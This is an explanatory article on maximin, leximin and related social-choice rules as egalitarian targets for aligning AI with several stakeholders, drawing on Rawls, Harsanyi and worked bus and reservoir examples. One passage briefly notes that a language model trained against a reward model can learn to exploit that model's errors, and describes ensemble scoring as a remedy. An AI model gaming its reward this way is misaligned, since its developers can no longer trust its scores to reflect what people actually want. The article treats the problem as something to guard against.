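# Maximin over individual stakeholders' utilities as an egalitarian target for AI alignment

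## What the rule says and what it needs

AI alignment studies how to make artificial intelligence systems act as people intend, but a single action by an AI often affects several people who want different things. Maximin over individual stakeholders' utilities is one proposed rule for choosing that action. The designer gives each affected person a separate utility function, which assigns every outcome a number for how good it is for that person. For each available action, the AI finds the lowest utility that anyone would receive, and it takes the action for which that lowest utility is highest. The political philosopher John Rawls did most to make the idea famous. Computer scientists have since applied it to driverless cars, to the training of language models, and to designs for an AI that would serve all of humanity.

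A stakeholder is a person, or a group that the designer treats as one person, whose utility enters the AI's calculation. People the designer leaves out do not influence the result, however badly the action harms them.

### Three rules and one table

Number the stakeholders from 1 to *n*, and write $U_i(x)$ for the utility of stakeholder *i* if the AI takes action *x*. The most familiar way to combine these numbers is the sum rule, or utilitarian rule, which Jeremy Bentham popularised from 1789. The AI chooses the action with the largest total:

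$$\max_x \; \big[\,U_1(x) + U_2(x) + \dots + U_n(x)\,\big]$$

Maximin, or the egalitarian rule, replaces the total with the lowest single entry:

$$\max_x \; \min_i \; U_i(x)$$

Many actions can share the same lowest utility, so theorists often prefer a refinement that Amartya Sen named leximin. Leximin sorts each action's utilities from lowest to highest and compares the lowest ones. If they are equal, it compares the second-lowest, then the third-lowest, and so on until two utilities differ.

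Suppose an AI plans the only bus route in a district where Ana, Ben and Cleo live, and has three routes to choose from.

| Action | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Sum | Lowest | Which rule picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast route | 16 | 16 | 0 | 32 | 0 | Sum rule |
| Town route | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 | Maximin (tie) |
| Hill route | 4 | 9 | 16 | 29 | 4 | Maximin (tie), leximin |

Under the sum rule the bus runs along the coast and Cleo gets nothing. Maximin rules out the coast route but ranks the town and the hill equally, since the lowest utility is 4 on both. Leximin breaks the tie in favour of the hill, where the second-lowest utility is 9, compared with 4 for the town.

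The tie exposes a weakness in plain maximin. Switching from the town route to the hill route leaves Ana no worse off and helps both Ben and Cleo. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, distinguish two versions of the principle that such changes are good. The weak version covers only changes that benefit everybody, while the strong version covers any Pareto improvement. Maximin satisfies the weak version but violates the strong one, and leximin satisfies both.

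The label "egalitarian" can also mislead. Utilities are equal on the town route and far apart on the hill route, yet leximin favours the hill. Neither maximin nor leximin recommends making one person worse off when nobody else benefits. Critics object to the priority both rules give to the worst-off person. If Ana's utility on the hill route drops from 4 to 3.99, both rules favour the town route, even though Ben loses 5 and Cleo loses 12. In *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) describe the complaint that the slightest gain to the least advantaged person outweighs very large losses to everyone else.

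### The same formula for caution and for fairness

Engineers also use maximin for a purpose that has nothing to do with fairness. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) describes a robot whose designer wrote down a reward function, a score for outcomes, with grass and dirt in mind and forgot that the robot might one day meet lava. Many different reward functions fit what the designer wrote equally well. The robot therefore samples a set of them and picks the path $\xi$ that scores best under the least favourable one:

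$$\max_\xi \; \min_w \; w^\top \phi(\xi)$$

Here $\phi(\xi)$ describes the features of the path, and each *w* is one candidate set of weights on those features. In simulation, planning this way kept the robot off the lava in the simpler settings. But according to the paper, it also makes a robot avoid unfamiliar things that might be good, such as a pot of gold.

A second example comes from language-model training, where developers often train a model against a reward model, a learned function that scores answers in place of human judges. The language model can learn to exploit the reward model's errors. One remedy in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) is to train several reward models and give each answer the lowest of their scores. An inflated score from one reward model then does no harm if another doesn't make the same mistake.

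Replacing "candidate *w*" with "stakeholder *i*" in these formulas leaves the mathematics unchanged. D'Aspremont and Gevers treat the whole theory of combining people's utilities as an application of multi-objective decision theory, with each person's point of view as one objective. An algorithm that solves one problem will therefore solve the other, but the justification for using maximin over candidates does not transfer as easily to stakeholders.

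The three columns of the table could be three guesses about what Ana alone wants, of which at most one is right. If the AI then learns that the guess in Cleo's column is almost certainly wrong, the coast route becomes a sensible bet, and a few more questions to Ana might rule that guess out. If the columns instead describe three people, all three sets of numbers are true together, no further evidence can eliminate Cleo's, and she really does end up with 0 on the coast route. The argument for caution therefore depends on what the AI does not know, while anyone who defends maximin as fair has to explain why Cleo's claim beats the combined claims of Ana and Ben even when the AI knows everything about all three.

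Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, insisted on the same separation. He wrote that the equity criterion and the rule for choice under uncertainty "are two very different things", and he set out to defend the equity criterion without relying on the other. The distinction matters for AI because a system may be uncertain about each of several people's utilities. A designer who takes the minimum over every person and every guess about their utilities combines the two rules, and the person who seems worst off may only be the one whose utility is most uncertain.

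### What has to be comparable

Saying that Cleo at 0 is worse off than Ana at 16 requires an interpersonal comparison of utility. Even detailed knowledge of each person's preferences is not enough to make one. In the usual theory of utility, the zero point and unit of each person's scale are arbitrary, like those of Celsius and Fahrenheit, and there is no reason in the theory to think that two people's scales match.

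The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes two kinds of comparison between people's utilities. A level comparison compares one person's utility with another's, in the same outcome or different ones. A unit comparison compares one person's gain or loss from a change with another's. Maximin and leximin need level comparisons, while the sum rule needs unit comparisons.

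The bus table shows the difference. Add 5 to all three of Cleo's numbers. Nothing about her preferences has changed, nor has the size of any gain or loss to her. But the lowest utility on the coast route rises from 0 to 5, while Ana's 4 still sets the lowest on the other two routes, and maximin switches to the coast. The sums become 37, 17 and 34, in the same order as before. This holds for any constant *b* and any table, because *b* appears in every total and cancels when the AI compares two of them:

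$$\sum_i U_i(x) + b \;\ge\; \sum_i U_i(y) + b \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \sum_i U_i(x) \;\ge\; \sum_i U_i(y)$$

The sum rule is vulnerable to other changes in the numbers. Doubling Cleo's original numbers, as if she had been using a coarser unit, makes the totals 32 for the coast, 16 for the town and 45 for the hill, so the sum rule switches from the coast to the hill. Taking the square root of every original number causes the same switch, with totals of 8, 6 and 9. Because this operation is the same for all three people, whoever was worse off before is still worse off, so maximin still ties the town with the hill and leximin still picks the hill. Maximin can work with only a ranking of who is better off than whom, provided the ranking compares different people as well as different outcomes.

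Blackorby and Bossert report a theorem that Deschamps and Gevers proved in 1978 for societies of three or more people, which applies when both levels and units of utility are comparable. It requires that the ranking not depend on people's names, that every Pareto improvement count as better, that the ranking reflect some minimal concern for equity, and that people whom a choice leaves exactly as they were not affect the ranking. The only candidates are then leximin and the sum rule, with some leeway in how the sum rule breaks ties. Plain maximin is ruled out because it can treat a Pareto improvement as a tie. Leximin is also ruled out if tiny changes in utility must never flip the ranking abruptly, as Ana's lost hundredth of a point suggests.

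The theorem does not provide a way to obtain comparable numbers. One common method is to rescale each person's utility so that their worst available outcome counts as 0 and their best as 1. In the bus table, every route is then somebody's worst, so the lowest utility is 0 on all three and maximin cannot choose among them. Leximin picks the coast route, Cleo's worst, because Ana and Ben are both at 1 there. Rescaling also involves a moral judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that it is fair to treat a modest person content with cheap food as exactly as well off as someone whom only caviar satisfies. Rawls avoided the difficulty by comparing people's shares of "primary goods", such as basic liberties, instead of their welfare.

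For language models, utilities usually have to be inferred from people's choices between pairs of answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys the standard models of such data, in which the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between that person's utilities for the two. Adding a constant to all of one person's utilities doesn't change these chances, so the comparisons alone cannot reveal the utility levels that maximin needs.

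The problem is worse when each person supplies little data. Halpern and colleagues imagine one answer worth 2 to everyone and another worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Both answers have the same total utility, but an egalitarian rule prefers the first. If each person supplies a single comparison, the votes split evenly, as they would if everyone were indifferent. The survey also reports that, under certain structural conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the mix of preferences in the population, and a developer can then optimise any welfare rule. The models behind this result define utility as a weighted sum of an answer's known features, so people's utilities are comparable partly because of the formula the modeller chose.

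### Baselines, inaction and lotteries

A baseline is the outcome from which one counts gains and losses. It is often the outcome of inaction, where the AI leaves things as they are. Suppose the district's existing bus route gives Ana 3, Ben 5 and Cleo 2. The three new routes produce these gains and losses relative to that baseline.

| Action | Ana's gain | Ben's gain | Cleo's gain | Lowest gain |
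|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction (old route) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coast route | 13 | 11 | −2 | −2 |
| Town route | 1 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Hill route | 1 | 4 | 14 | 1 |

The acceptable set consists of the actions that leave no listed stakeholder below the baseline. Here it contains the hill route and inaction. To find this set, the AI only needs to know whether each stakeholder would end up below their own baseline. It doesn't have to compare Ana's utility with Ben's, so the set appeals to designers who distrust interpersonal comparisons.

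Maximin ranks the options differently when applied to gains rather than levels. On levels, the town route beats inaction despite Ben's small loss, because it raises the lowest utility from 2 to 4. On gains, inaction beats the town route, because the town route leaves Ben worse off. The ranking changes because subtracting each person's baseline shifts each person's scale by a different amount, as in the earlier point about constants.

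The result also holds beyond this table. Inaction gives everyone a gain of 0, so an AI that applies maximin to gains will strictly prefer to act only if some action benefits every stakeholder. Adding a stakeholder can remove actions from the acceptable set but can never add one. Something similar happens when maximin is used for caution. In *Inverse Reward Design*, a robot that scores its initial state as 0 under every candidate reward function tends to stay where it is when the candidates disagree strongly. The paper's general lesson is that rewards need a reference point. The best one in its tests was the average features of the environment in which the designer had written the reward, rather than the initial state.

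A lottery is a random choice among actions with stated probabilities. Suppose a fair coin decides between the coast and the hill. Before the toss, Ana can expect 10 on average, Ben 12.5 and Cleo 8, so the lowest expected utility is 8, twice what any single route guarantees. After the toss, the worst-off person still has either 0 or 4. We must therefore choose whether to apply maximin before or after the draw. Mongin and Pivato's *Rawls's difference principle and maximin rule of allocation* discusses this distinction for cases in which society does not know what resources each person will receive. Lotteries also require more information about utilities. Maximin over definite actions needs only a ranking of who is better off than whom, but averages are meaningful only if the sizes of the gaps are too. If we again take square roots of the utilities, the coin's lowest expected value is 2, no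 better than choosing the hill for certain.

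## Rawls's original position and Harsanyi's objections

The best-known argument for putting the worst-off first is a thought experiment about a fair agreement. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999; first published 1971) asks us to imagine people in an "original position", where they choose, once and for all, the principles that will govern their society. They choose behind a "veil of ignorance", not knowing their own class, talents or aims in life, so they can't tailor the principles to suit themselves. The economist John Harsanyi had used a similar device in the 1950s, but concluded that rational people behind the veil would maximise average utility, which gives the same ranking as the sum rule when the number of people is fixed.

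### The agreement behind the veil

The people behind the veil want primary goods, such as liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, because these are useful whatever a person's aims are. As Rawls tells it, they start from an equal division because nobody can expect more than an equal share or has a reason to accept less. They then notice that some inequalities leave everyone better off than equality would. Higher pay, for example, may cover the cost of training people for skilled work. Because they feel no envy, they don't object to such inequalities. But since they started from equality, those who gain least have something like a veto, and those who gain more must be able to justify their gains to them. This leads to the difference principle, under which inequalities of income, wealth and authority are just only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged.

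Rawls ranks equal basic liberties first, fair equality of opportunity second, and the difference principle last. A society that can secure the basic liberties may not trade them for economic gains, even gains to its poorest members.

Rawls supports this agreement by comparing it with the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty. He does not think the rule is suitable in general, but he considers it reasonable when the chooser has little or no basis for estimating probabilities, cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and faces alternatives with intolerable worst outcomes. He argues that the original position has all three features. The veil hides the odds of ending up in any particular position. His principles already secure a satisfactory minimum. Other principles, including the sum rule, might permit serious losses of liberty for some people if others gained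 enough. The agreement is also permanent, so each person must be able to live with it even if they turn out to be one of the losers, a consideration Rawls calls the strains of commitment.

These conditions support guaranteeing a decent minimum more clearly than they support maximizing the minimum. Rawls later accepted that they lend little support to the difference principle on its own, and he instead defended the principle as an expression of reciprocity between citizens.

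### From institutions to single decisions

Rawls meant his principles for the basic structure of society, which the Prindle Institute (2026) lists as the constitution, the judiciary, property law, the economy and the family. The difference principle therefore applies to institutions, whereas an AI that maximises the lowest utility each time it acts applies maximin to individual actions.

| | Difference principle | AI using maximin |
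|---|---|---|
| What it ranks | Basic institutions | Single actions |
| Whose position counts | The least advantaged group | The lowest individual on the list |
| What it measures | Expected share of primary goods over a life | Utility in one outcome |
| What takes priority over it | Equal liberties and fair opportunity | Nothing, unless the designer adds it |

Even the usual reading of the principle as leximin differs from what Rawls intended. Shenoy and Martin describe his lexical version, which first maximises the welfare of a representative member of the worst-off class, then of the second worst-off class, and so on. *Who are the least advantaged?* (2006) points out that Rawls gave priority to the total or average benefits of a least advantaged group, which includes more people than the very worst-off, so large enough gains to some members can outweigh a loss to another. The same study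 finds that several plausible ways of defining the group yield something close to leximin if the resulting rankings must contain no cycles.

An AI system could still be important enough to count as part of the basic structure. Westerstrand (2024) reports in *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* that scholars disagree about where that structure ends. Some include only institutions with legal power to coerce, while others include any institution that profoundly affects people's lives. Westerstrand applies Rawls's principles to every organisation that provides or deploys AI. An AI that set a whole country's taxes and benefits would be a strong candidate under either view. Software that chooses between two collisions for a car is a much weaker candidate, although one proposed rule for making that choice uses Rawls's veil of ignorance.

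The distinction between institutions and single decisions matters in practice because a rule can protect the worst-off in each decision and still leave them worse off overall. Suppose a committee awards stipends to two students, Dana and Eli, in two rounds. Each pair of numbers gives Dana's stipend first, then Eli's.

| | Equal option | Unequal option |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | (2, 2) | (2, 5) |
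| Round 2 | (2, 2) | (6, 2) |
| Total | (4, 4) | (8, 7) |

In each round, the unequal option does not benefit the student who would have less. A committee that permits inequality only when it benefits the worse-off student therefore chooses the equal option twice, and both students finish with 4. If it had chosen the unequal option both times, the worse-off student would have finished with 7.

With these numbers, maximin ranks the options in each round equally, because the lowest stipend is always 2. Leximin would choose the unequal options. But the problem returns for both rules if the equal option gives each student 3 instead of 2. Both rules then choose it in both rounds, and the students finish with 6 each, less than the 7 that the worse-off student could have had. The two inequalities favour different people and largely cancel out, but a committee that considers one round at a time will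 miss this.

An AI could avoid this mistake by applying maximin to its whole series of decisions. It would then have to predict its own later decisions and those of other systems that affect the same people. *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) similarly argues that applying the principle locally is not enough to make a society fair.

Rawls discusses a related argument from the economist Francis Edgeworth, that if a society maximises total utility on many occasions, each person's gains and losses will probably even out and everyone can expect to do well in the long run. Rawls answers that this works only when the decisions are small and roughly independent and their benefits fall on people more or less at random. Class and inherited advantage don't meet these conditions, so he rejects the argument as applied to the basic structure of society.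 He says that at best it gives the principle of utility a subordinate place in lesser questions of policy. Many of an AI's everyday decisions may be lesser questions in this sense, and for those Rawls's reasoning is compatible with the sum rule, unless the same people keep losing.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's version of the veil gives the chooser an equal chance of becoming each of the *n* people in society. A chooser who maximises expected utility, meaning the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities, will rank societies by

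$$\frac{1}{n}U_1(x) + \frac{1}{n}U_2(x) + \dots + \frac{1}{n}U_n(x)$$

In 1955 Harsanyi also proved a theorem that supports summing utilities without relying on a veil of ignorance. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain it in terms of prospects, which assign probabilities to possible outcomes. The first premise is that each person's ranking of prospects and the moral ranking all obey the axioms of expected utility theory. The second, ex-ante Pareto, is that if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good morally, and if it is also better for someone, it is morally better. Together, these premises imply that the moral ranking must follow a weighted sum of individual utilities.

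The proof depends on comparing two coin tosses. Suppose an AI is dividing fruit between Ana and Ben, who both like bananas best and coconuts least. For each of them, a banana has utility 1 and a coconut has utility 0. An apple has utility *a* for Ana, and a strawberry has utility *s* for Ben. Let *V* be the moral value of an allocation, listed with Ana's fruit first. *V* is 1 when both get bananas and 0 when both get coconuts.

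In one toss, heads gives Ana an apple and Ben a strawberry, while tails gives both of them coconuts. In the other, heads gives Ana an apple and Ben a coconut, while tails gives Ana a coconut and Ben a strawberry. Ana has an even chance of an apple or a coconut in both tosses, and Ben has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Ex-ante Pareto therefore makes the two tosses equally good, and expected utility theory turns this into an equation:

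$$\tfrac12 V(\text{apple, strawberry}) + \tfrac12 \cdot 0 = \tfrac12 V(\text{apple, coconut}) + \tfrac12 V(\text{coconut, strawberry})$$

If Ben gets a coconut whatever happens, only Ana's interests are at stake and moral value must follow her scale. So *V*(apple, coconut) equals *wa*, where *w* is the moral value of a banana for Ana and a coconut for Ben. In the same way, *V*(coconut, strawberry) equals *vs* for some weight *v*. Multiplying the equation by 2 gives

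$$V(\text{apple, strawberry}) = wa + vs$$

If well-being is comparable between people, a further requirement of impartiality puts everyone on the same utility scale and removes the unequal weights.

Anyone who accepts maximin has to reject one of the premises, as the coin toss between the coast and hill bus routes shows. If the AI applies maximin to each passenger's expected utility before the toss, the toss beats choosing the hill outright. But the hill is better than the coast under maximin, and the independence axiom of expected utility theory implies that no gamble between two options beats getting the better one for certain.

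If the AI instead applies maximin to each final outcome, the toss has an average lowest utility of 2 and the town route has 4, so the AI chooses the town route. Yet each passenger's expected utility is at least twice as high from the toss, so this choice violates ex-ante Pareto. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that critics have challenged both premises. Neither challenge is absurd, since a coin toss can seem fairer than giving the benefit to one person, and a gamble that appeals to everyone in advance may still leave somebody with nothing.

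The theorem also does not by itself establish utilitarianism, as Amartya Sen pointed out. It concerns numbers that represent rankings of prospects, and these numbers need not measure how well off people are. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. Two people at 5 then have a higher total utility than one person at 10 and another at 0, even though total well-being is the same. Harsanyi's conclusion still holds, but it now favours equality of well-being.

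To close the gap, a utilitarian can add that a prospect is better for a person whenever it gives them higher expected well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk acknowledge that this looks implausible at first, because it makes an even gamble between doubling your well-being and losing all of it as good as keeping what you have. Even without this addition, the theorem establishes that an AI that accepts its premises must be as cautious about risks within one life as it is about inequality between lives. The closer it comes to maximin between people, the more good gambles it must refuse on a single person's behalf.

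*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) cites the theorem to justify average utility as the target for training language models. This target can conflict with a majority vote. In a case like one in the paper, 70% of users gain 1 from an answer and 30% lose 4. The average is −0.5, so the sum rule rejects the answer that most users prefer.

### Harsanyi's examples and Rawls's replies

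Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, begins with a choice between a tedious, badly paid job in New York and an excellent job in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means catching a plane, which might crash. Maximin therefore rules out the Chicago job, however unlikely the crash and however much better the job, and by the same reasoning it rules out ever crossing a street.

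This example does not count against Rawls, who had already said that maximin is a poor guide to most choices under uncertainty. Harsanyi makes a better point when he argues that, in the cases where maximin does seem sensible, expected utility recommends nearly the same thing. Rawls's own illustration of the rule fits this pattern. Its three possible decisions have worst results of −\$700, −\$800 and +\$500, so maximin selects the last. That decision also has the highest average if the three possible circumstances are equally likely.

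Harsanyi's moral examples are more damaging. In one, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One patient is otherwise healthy and would recover fully, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. As Harsanyi applies it, the difference principle requires giving the drug to the cancer patient, who is less fortunate. In another example, a society can spend its surplus either on teaching advanced mathematics to someone with exceptional talent and a passion for the subject, or on training that would slightly help someone with a severe intellectual disability. The principle requires the training, even if paying for it meant that many other people had to go without higher education.

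Rawls thought such priority followed from Kant's principle that we should treat people as ends and not merely as means. Harsanyi replied that refusing someone a scarce drug does not use that person for anybody's benefit, and that if it did, refusing the drug to the patient who needs it more would be a worse offence. This reply seems right. Kant's principle may rule out some ways of benefiting the many, but it doesn't determine which patient a doctor should treat.

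In 1974 Rawls gave a more direct answer, which Harsanyi discusses in a postscript. Rawls said that maximin "is a macro not a micro principle", and he did not intend it for a doctor's treatment of patients or a university's treatment of students. Harsanyi replied that a country must also decide whether its medical resources should go first to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill, and that this choice affects several hundred thousand people.

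If Rawls's distinction is only about numbers, Harsanyi's objection succeeds, because it is hard to see why a moral principle should change once enough people are involved. But Rawls can also reply that the difference principle compares shares of primary goods such as income and wealth, so a rich cancer patient is not among the least advantaged. This reply protects the principle from the antibiotic case, but it leaves serious illness to some other part of the theory. It also doesn't work for an AI that maximises the lowest utility. Illness lowers a patient's utility just as poverty does, so the AI will give the antibiotic to the patient with cancer.

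Rawls raises another objection himself. Under the difference principle, whether the better-off may gain a billion dollars can depend on whether the worst-off gain or lose a penny. He compares this to a choice between a gamble that yields 0 or *n* and one that yields 1/*n* or 1. Maximin always requires the second, because 1/*n* is more than 0. When *n* is a million, this means giving up a chance of a million to guarantee a millionth, and Rawls agrees that for a large enough *n* this is irrational.

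Rawls answers that real societies do not face such choices. He argues that equal liberties, open careers and competition keep inequalities from growing very large, and that the gains of the better-off are tied to gains for everyone else. This economic claim may well be true of the institutions he had in mind, but it does not apply to an AI that picks from an arbitrary set of actions, where a tiny gain for one person can easily come with enormous losses for others.

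Rawls and Harsanyi also disagreed about probabilities. Rawls argued that people behind the veil have no evidence that they are equally likely to be anyone, so they should give little weight to calculations that assume it. Harsanyi replied that nobody can avoid such assumptions. If you can bet \$100 for or against a candidate at no cost, your choice shows whether you think the candidate's chances are above or below one half. He argued that someone who follows maximin acts as if they were practically certain to end up in the worst position, and that this assumption is harder to defend than equal odds.

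Harsanyi adds that the equal chances can also express a moral principle, that everyone's interests deserve the same weight. This is his strongest reply, because a moral principle needs no statistical evidence. It also means that the result depends less on the veil than it seemed to. Rawls complains that assuming equal chances is an indirect way of stipulating the principle of utility. One could make a similar complaint about Rawls, since much of each result depends on how the chooser is described, and he describes people who care little for anything above the guaranteed minimum.

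Philosophers still dispute what the parties would choose. Johan Gustafsson has argued that they would reject the difference principle. Motchoulski and Smolenski (2019), in *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness*, reply that his models assume that what is rational for an individual is also rational for a group, which begs the question in favour of utilitarianism. Experiments that put volunteers behind a veil of ignorance can show what people choose, but not whether the choice is a good one.

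### An axiom that leads to leximin

It is possible to defend leximin without imagining a veil. Sen proposed in 1973 that if one person gets less welfare than another from every level of income, a fair division should give that person more income. Peter Hammond generalised the idea in 1976. Suppose that a choice between *x* and *y* affects only two people, and that Ben is better off than Ana either way. Ana prefers *x* and Ben prefers *y*:

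$$U_{\text{Ben}}(y) > U_{\text{Ben}}(x) > U_{\text{Ana}}(x) > U_{\text{Ana}}(y)$$

Suppose Ana is worse off than Ben under both *x* and *y*, Ana does better under *x*, Ben does better under *y*, and no one else is affected. Hammond's equity axiom holds that *x* is then at least as good as *y*. The axiom covers only conflicts between two people, and Ben always stays better off than Ana, but it places no other limit on how much Ben may lose or how little Ana may gain.

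Applying the axiom repeatedly gives the worst-off absolute priority. An example compares the hill bus route, with Ana's utility lowered to 3.99, to the town route. Each row of the table is at least as good as the one above it.

| Ana | Ben | Cleo | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.99 | 9 | 16 | Hill route with Ana's loss |
| 3.993 | 4 | 16 | Equity axiom, Ana against Ben |
| 3.996 | 4 | 4 | Equity axiom, Ana against Cleo |
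| 4 | 4 | 4 | Pareto improvement (town route) |

The last step is a strict improvement, so the town route is better overall, however small Ana's gain. The same method works against a million people if we divide Ana's gain into a million and one parts, using one part for each conflict and the last for the Pareto improvement. Leximin is the only possible rule that satisfies Hammond's axiom and strong Pareto, ranks options only by people's utilities, and is indifferent to their names.

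D'Aspremont and Gevers reached a similar result in 1977 by restricting the information about utility that a rule can use. If levels of utility can be compared between people but the sizes of gains and losses cannot, a rule cannot weigh a large loss to one person against a small gain to another. If the rule must also satisfy strong Pareto, disregard people's names and ignore anyone the choice does not affect, it must be either leximin, which gives absolute priority to the worst-off, or leximax, which gives it to the best-off. Adding a very weak equity condition excludes leximax.

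This is a good argument for leximin when an AI has no information about the size of gains and losses. When it does have that information, Hammond's axiom requires it to ignore it, and that needs a separate defence. A weaker principle, the Pigou-Dalton principle, applies only when Ana gains as much as Ben loses. It favours the worse-off without requiring anyone to accept a huge loss for a tiny gain to someone else.

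### Between the sum and the minimum

Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. It adds up well-being after applying a function *f* that rises ever more slowly:

$$\max_x \; \big[\, f(w_1(x)) + f(w_2(x)) + \dots + f(w_n(x)) \,\big]$$

If the numbers in the bus table measure well-being and *f* is the square root, the hill route wins, even if Ana loses her hundredth of a point. But the priority given to the worst off is limited. One person's fall from 1 to 0 removes 1 unit of moral value, while a rise from 100 to 101 adds about 0.05, so 21 such rises outweigh the fall. A more sharply curved *f* raises the number of people needed, and extreme versions come close to leximin. Choosing *f* is a moral judgement, and an AI also needs sufficiently precise well-being numbers to apply it.

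In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) defends a different compromise, relative prioritarianism, which weights people by their rank in well-being. Buchak keeps Harsanyi's version of the veil but replaces expected utility with a theory that lets a rational person give extra weight to worse outcomes. Buchak adds that when we choose for people whose attitudes to risk we don't know, we should be cautious within reasonable limits.

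The calculation starts with the level that everyone reaches and adds each further gain, weighted according to the share of people who receive it. In Buchak's example, a policy leaves 20% of people at utility 1, 50% at 4, 29% at 6 and 1% at 7. The alternative gives everyone 4. The policy's average is 4.01, so the sum rule narrowly prefers it, while maximin scores it at 1 and rejects it. Suppose now that a gain reaching a share *p* of people has weight *p*². The 80% who get at least 3 more than the minimum receive a weight of 0.64, and the shares above them shrink in the same way:

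$$1 + (0.64)(3) + (0.09)(2) + (0.0001)(1) = 3.1001$$

The equal alternative wins, though not because the worst-off alone decide the matter.

For three bus passengers, this rule weights the lowest, middle and highest utilities in the ratio 5 : 3 : 1. The coast route scores 64/9, or about 7.1, and the hill scores 7, so the AI would choose the coast and leave Cleo with nothing. With *p*³ instead of *p*², it would choose the hill. Under *p*², the lowest person's weight is always less than twice the average weight, however long the list is. Adding one unhappy stakeholder to a million others therefore changes the result only slightly, whereas under maximin that person can determine it completely.

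Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, keeps Rawls's conclusion but changes the argument for it. In his late defence from reciprocity, Rawls imagines society moving away from equality as taxes on higher earners fall. Both richer and poorer groups gain until the poorer group's income peaks. After that, the richer group can gain only at the poorer group's expense. Rawls thinks reciprocity requires society to stop at the peak.

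Suppose that equality gives both groups 10, the peak gives the poorer group 20 and the richer group 30, and a lower tax gives them 18 and 50. Otsuka objects that these are alternative policies rather than successive steps, so we don't have to consider the peak first. The lower tax also benefits both groups compared with equality, and if we start from there, moving to the peak takes 20 from the richer group and gives the poorer group 2. So the fact that both groups do better at the peak than under equality doesn't show that the peak is better than the lower tax. The objection is convincing, and it applies to any AI whose acceptable set contains several options that benefit everyone.

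Otsuka himself defends the difference principle by asking whether particular people are better or worse off than they could have been. Under the low-tax policy, members of the poorer group have less than others and less than they could have had. At the peak, members of the richer group have less than they could have had but still more than the poorer group. A government can cite this difference when justifying the peak to each person.

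The comparison is simple because the same people are in the poorer group under both policies. Otsuka warns that Rawls's reciprocity argument runs into serious difficulties when different people are worst off under different policies, which will often happen when an AI compares individuals. Cleo is worst off if the bus takes the coast route, with a utility of 0, but Ana is worst off if it takes the hill route, with 4. Ana would have had 16 on the coast route, so telling her that the lowest utility is now higher does not answer her complaint. The AI's designer would have to explain why her loss of 12 matters less than Cleo's gain of 16.

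## A worked example: how each added stakeholder narrows what the AI may do

The bus example had the same three passengers throughout, but adding stakeholders can change what maximin recommends. If the AI measures gains from a baseline, each new person either leaves the AI as free as before or pushes it closer to inaction.

Suppose an AI manages a reservoir for four farmers. It can keep the present schedule of water releases, which counts as inaction, or switch to schedule A, B or C. The table gives each farmer's gain or loss compared with the present schedule, in units that we can compare between people.

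| Action | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 6 | 2 | −1 | −3 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 1 | −2 | 6 |
| C | −2 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

### Adding people one at a time

| People on the list | Lowest gain: A, B, C | Maximin picks | Sum rule picks | Acceptable set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 3, −2 | A (6) | A | A, B, inaction |
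| 1 and 2 | 2, 3, −2 | B (3) | A | A, B, inaction |
| 1, 2 and 3 | −1, 1, −2 | B (1) | B | B, inaction |
| All four | −3, −2, −2 | Inaction (0) | B | Inaction |

With only person 1 on the list, maximin picks A. Adding person 2 shifts the choice to B, which gives both of them at least 3. Person 3 would lose under A but gain a little under B, so B remains the choice. Person 4 would lose under both A and B, and C would harm person 1. The AI therefore keeps the old schedule, and the first three farmers give up gains totaling 8 to spare person 4 a loss of 2. The sum rule would pick B despite that loss.

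Persons 1 and 4 alone would have produced this deadlock, since person 4 loses from A and B and person 1 loses from C. A deadlock never needs more objectors than there are alternatives to inaction, because one objector to each alternative is enough.

Political scientists have studied the same effect in governments. Tsebelis, in *Veto Players*, argues that policy is harder to change when more actors can veto a change or when those actors are further apart ideologically. *Veto players in presidential regimes* describes the "winset" of the status quo, the set of policies that every veto player prefers to it, and treats a larger winset as a sign that change is more likely. The acceptable set is almost the same, but it also includes actions that leave some people as well off as before.

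By contrast, adding stakeholders generally widens the set of efficient, or Pareto optimal, actions. An action is Pareto optimal if no other available action is a Pareto improvement on it. *Can we reach Pareto optimal outcomes using bottom-up approaches?* (2016) proves that an outcome that is Pareto optimal for one group remains so when more people join, except in some cases of indifference. For person 1 alone, only A is Pareto optimal. Person 2 adds B to the set, person 3 adds C, and person 4 adds inaction. With all four people included, every available action is Pareto optimal, but only inaction meets the requirement that nobody lose.

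### Why the choice can only narrow

Write $g_i(x)$ for person *i*'s gain from action *x*, and *N* for the list of stakeholders. The acceptable set is an intersection, with one condition for each person:

$$S(N) = \bigcap_{i \in N} \{x : g_i(x) \ge 0\}$$

Adding person *j* intersects this set with one more condition. That can remove actions but cannot bring any back.

The best lowest gain that the AI can achieve is

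$$v(N) = \max_x \; \min_{i \in N} \; g_i(x)$$

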